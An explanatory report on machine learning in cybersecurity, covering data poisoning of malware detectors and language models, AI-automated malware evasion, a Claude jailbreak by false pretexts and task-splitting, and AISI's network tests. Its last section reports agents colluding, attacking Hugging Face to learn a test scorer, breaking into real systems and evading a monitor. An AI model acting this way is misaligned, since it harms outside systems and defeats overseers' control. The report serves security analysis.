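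That version assumes an attacker who can change any feature. Careless changes break real programs, and the team's tool could safely alter only 17 features. With that restriction and the same number of poisoned files, the model still detected between 56% and 83% of marked malware, depending on how the attacker chose the pattern. More than a third of the malicious programs also lost their harmful function when the tool altered them. The size of commercial training sets is another obstacle. Severi and colleagues estimate that these sets contain tens to hundreds of millions of files, so poisoning 1% of one would take at least a hundred thousand uploads and perhaps several million.

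Giles had warned about companies that fail to remove anomalous entries from their data, and the experiment gives some idea of how much such cleaning helps. When the pattern was unusual, a standard anomaly detector found all 6,000 poisoned files, though it also threw out between 11,000 and 15,000 clean ones. When the team used a pattern that already occurred in many genuine files, the detector found only 204 of the 6,000 in the data for the decision-tree model. Two other defences did not solve the problem either. However, this stealthier pattern was less effective for the attacker, because the model still caught 83% of marked malware.

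The team chose its patterns with a tool that shows how much each feature contributed to a model's decisions. Giles had presented poor explainability as a problem for defenders, but tools that reduce it can also help attackers choose which features to target.

These poisoning results all come from the laboratory, and Severi and colleagues reported no case of a criminal using such an attack against a vendor. The closest real parallel is the fake certificate traffic sent to Microsoft, whose senders also seem to have supplied their own data instead of switching labels.

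### Two wider assessments

Taddeo and colleagues drew a philosophical conclusion from weaknesses of this kind in 2019. They defined trust as handing over a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as handing it over while keeping some control, including the power to stop it. Trust makes sense only if past behaviour is a good guide to future behaviour, and the possibility of a hidden trigger makes it a poor one. Testing in advance cannot fill the gap either, since nobody can try every possible alteration of every input. They concluded that trust in these systems was unwarranted but that organisations should go on using them under three controls:

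- **In-house development.** Suppliers should build their own models and should collect, check and store the training data themselves.
- **Adversarial training.** Suppliers should attack their models during development and train them on the results.
- **Constant monitoring.** Suppliers should keep a copy of the deployed system in a controlled environment, attack it regularly, and investigate when the deployed system behaves differently from the copy.

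The first measure would block the route that Severi and colleagues used, but vendors rely on outside files because they cannot easily collect enough clean software themselves. The second might well have caught Cylance's mistake. The third, monitoring a system against a copy, would fail if an attacker poisoned the data before training, because the copy would contain the same hidden trigger as the original and the two would agree. It would work better against someone who tampers with a system after its release. Taddeo and colleagues recognised that all three measures might cost too much for ordinary commercial products, and insisted on the full set only for national security and defence.

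Musser and Garriott, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, focused more on how much good machine learning had done. They judged it transformative compared with a world that had no machine learning, because some industries had gone from several hundred possible signs of attack a day to several million, more than people could have sorted through unaided. But compared with the past, defenders had mostly just kept pace with a growing number of attacks, and the shortage of skilled staff was about as worrying as before.

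They were also unimpressed by the newest methods. A 2018 review of several dozen experiments had found that deep learning was not reliably more accurate than much older techniques at recognising known types of network attack. Giles had mentioned generative adversarial networks as a way to guess a defender's algorithms. In research, attackers could use these networks to get past intrusion detectors, but detectors trained against them became better at resisting such attacks.

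Musser and Garriott therefore expected gains to remain incremental without a major breakthrough. They thought machine learning was very unlikely to automate whole stretches of security work in the near to medium term, but by 2026 agents built on language models had made that forecast out of date.

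## 2024 to December 2026: the warnings applied to language models

The models in Giles's article scored files and network connections, and a person or a fixed rule decided what to do next. Many security products now also contain language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can read and write text and code. With the right tools, a language model can act as an agent. It can read an alert, search the company's records for related events, write up what probably happened and, if its owner allows it, disable an account or disconnect a machine.

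A mistake can therefore do more damage than before. A detector's mistake means a missed file or wasted time for an analyst, but an agent may also shut down a healthy system or close the case on a real intruder. The models are also general-purpose. A model that can investigate a break-in can often help commit one, which Microsoft's malware detector could not do, and attackers and defenders can rent it from the same supplier.

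### How many documents it takes to poison a model

Severi and colleagues had measured poisoned data as a share of the training data, as had earlier researchers working on language models. If an attack's success depends on that share, a huge training set is fairly safe, because even a tiny percentage of it is more than an attacker could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

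The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). As is normal, they trained larger models on more text, up to about 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The researchers trained each combination three times to allow for chance.

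The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The team judged success by how much less predictable a model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on its scale meant visible nonsense, and the increase for models trained on 250 poisoned documents was more than 200. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest models, but the extra text did not protect it.

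Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which a company adapts a finished model with a smaller set of examples. They taught a Meta model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000. Fine-tuning is probably more relevant to security vendors, since few can afford to train a large language model from scratch.

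The study has large gaps as evidence about security products, none of which the team tested. An attacker would want a model that dismisses the alerts caused by one particular intruder, and Souly and colleagues acknowledged that more complicated behaviour might take more documents. They also did not check whether a trigger planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that companies add later. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger. The result also may not apply to the malware detectors that Severi and colleagues poisoned, which learn differently from language models.

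The study does remove one reason for complacency, the belief that nobody could corrupt enough of a very large training set to matter. Souly and colleagues pointed out that defenders still have the advantage of being able to inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the poison. Microsoft's team caught the fake certificate traffic in roughly this way, but that traffic caused an unusually large disturbance, and a few hundred documents on the public web would not.

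### Evasion becomes routine

In 2025 a researcher at the security firm Outflank spent about three months and $1,600 training a freely available language model to write malware, which got past Microsoft Defender about 8% of the time, according to Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time*. A low success rate matters little to an attacker who can test files in private and discard the failures, as Klein and Peters had warned ten years earlier.

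At least one espionage group has automated that routine, as Anderson did in the laboratory in 2017. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then prepared it for use. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and its human members intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

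The economics matter more than the technique. Attackers used to spend time and money building new tools to get around each new signature. If agents can do that work in the background, defenders bear most of the expense. Anthropic said only that attackers could outpace defenders "at least in theory", and one group's habits don't show how often the method beats any particular product. But the case weakens the advice that followed the Cylance bypass, to keep signatures alongside machine learning. Signatures are still worth having, though they will probably go out of date faster.

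Attackers can also plant text that a language model will mistake for an instruction, a method called prompt injection. Anthropic listed it among the methods that opportunistic criminals were using against AI software. Any scanner that uses a language model to read suspicious files is exposed to prompt injection, because it has to read text that an attacker wrote.

### "Autonomous" products and the people behind them

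In 2018 vendors sold machine learning as AI. By 2025 some of them were selling AI as "autonomous", but Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argued in *Cybersecurity AI* that most of these products were only automated. An automated system carries out tasks its designers specified in advance, while an autonomous one adapts to situations they did not foresee. Drawing on robotics, Mayoral-Vilches adapted the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 3, a system can carry out a complete attack sequence in a well-defined situation but needs a person for unusual cases. At level 4, it can also propose fixes, with little human help. Level 5 needs no human, and he thought no product had reached it.

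His main example was XBOW, an AI system that searches for security flaws. In 2025 it reached the top of a leaderboard at HackerOne, a site where companies pay for reports of flaws in their software. XBOW's maker advertised a "fully autonomous" tester that needed no human input, but its security staff had reviewed the system's roughly 1,060 findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches worried that customers who believe such advertising will reduce human oversight just when they need it most, which is a more specific version of Giles's warning.

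Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial interest in the argument. He works for Alias Robotics, which develops a competing tool called CAI, the only product his table places at level 4. The XBOW example is also less damning than he suggests. The company said it reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, so the review doesn't prove that the software needed it. His definition of level 5 is strict, because it excludes any system whose decisions a person can veto. A very capable system with a cautious owner would therefore never qualify. He offered no data on whether security teams relax their oversight, but reasonably inferred that they do from experience with robots.

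AISI, which has nothing to sell, provides more helpful evidence of what the tools deliver. Its staff spent two weeks using several advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. So the models can help a competent team, but AISI had engineers and security specialists to judge the results. Giles was concerned about companies with too few such people. Such a company might get the same list of suspected problems and not know which ones to believe.

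### Attacks run by AI

In early 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described one in which AI carried out most of the attack. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its Claude models to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic identified the group as sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

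The group gave Claude a target, and Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of this tactical work without help. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding what data to take. In one sequence, from the first scan to a foothold inside the network, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

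Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually. The coordination was new, but the hacking tools were mostly standard and freely available.

Overreliance was a problem for the attackers too. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company could see only what happened on its own service, and it used the case to argue that defenders need Claude too, which is in its commercial interest. But it had little to gain from inventing a story in which spies tricked its product.

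By 2026 many more attackers were working with AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported that the methods of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one criminal case, the intruders used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so most attacks are presumably slower, but a company that left its alerts until the next morning would have lost control of its cloud systems in this one.

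#### AISI's hardest test

The best evidence on what the newest models can do alone comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, unlike AISI's earlier networks, which contained a weak path for models to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

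Two OpenAI models broke in every time they completed a run:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen before in its test networks. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

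The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do, a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, and there were no active defenders. The test therefore shows that the models can get through a well-configured network, but not whether a detection product, the kind Giles wrote about, would have detected them. Even in the fastest run, a security team that noticed the attack would have had several hours to respond.

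AISI considered the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. Security teams also routinely attack networks to test them, so the results count against Musser and Garriott's 2021 forecast.

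### Flaws that defenders found first

Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The clearest results come from Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. Mozilla first scanned its code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in one release. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150, according to a Mozilla post that the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Schneier called the number extraordinary. In its advisory of 21 April for the same release, Mozilla (2026) credited Anthropic researchers who had used Claude with finding a flaw whose impact it rated "high". This is strong evidence because Firefox's maintainers accepted the findings and changed their code.

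Anthropic's totals are much larger and harder to check. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure important software before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The model flagged 23,019 potential flaws in open-source software. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) gives an estimate of 6,202 for those of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

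Schneier was less impressed by these totals than by the Firefox result. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he welcomed the discoveries but found "something fishy about the data". Almost none of the flaws had a patch, and he objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. There is good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, because attackers could use them, but outsiders then can't tell how serious the flaws are. Kaspersky had made much the same complaint about security start-ups ten years earlier.

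By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had fixed 75 of them. Repairs were slow because many of these developers were short of time and already had a flood of poor AI-written bug reports to deal with. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. Security teams in Cisco's 2018 survey also struggled to keep up with their alerts. Even a finished patch protects only those who install it, and Anthropic found criminals racing to exploit flaws after the fixes came out.

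Language models may be better suited to finding flaws than to spotting intruders, because a suspected flaw is easier to check. XBOW's software, for example, tests some suspected flaws in a real browser, which removes many false positives before a person sees them. With network traffic, which Marty considered the harder problem, a language model can collect more context about a connection than an older detector could, but it often has no way to test whether the connection is malicious. The large numbers of flaws found are therefore poor evidence that a product will recognise an attack in progress.

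### AI agents that broke into real systems

The article did not consider that an AI system under test might attack outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, examined a July 2026 security test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. Their instructions said they had no internet access. The models discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly,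 though they did not try to hide what they did. One type of monitor that Anthropic later tested would have missed the worst of the four incidents, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated.
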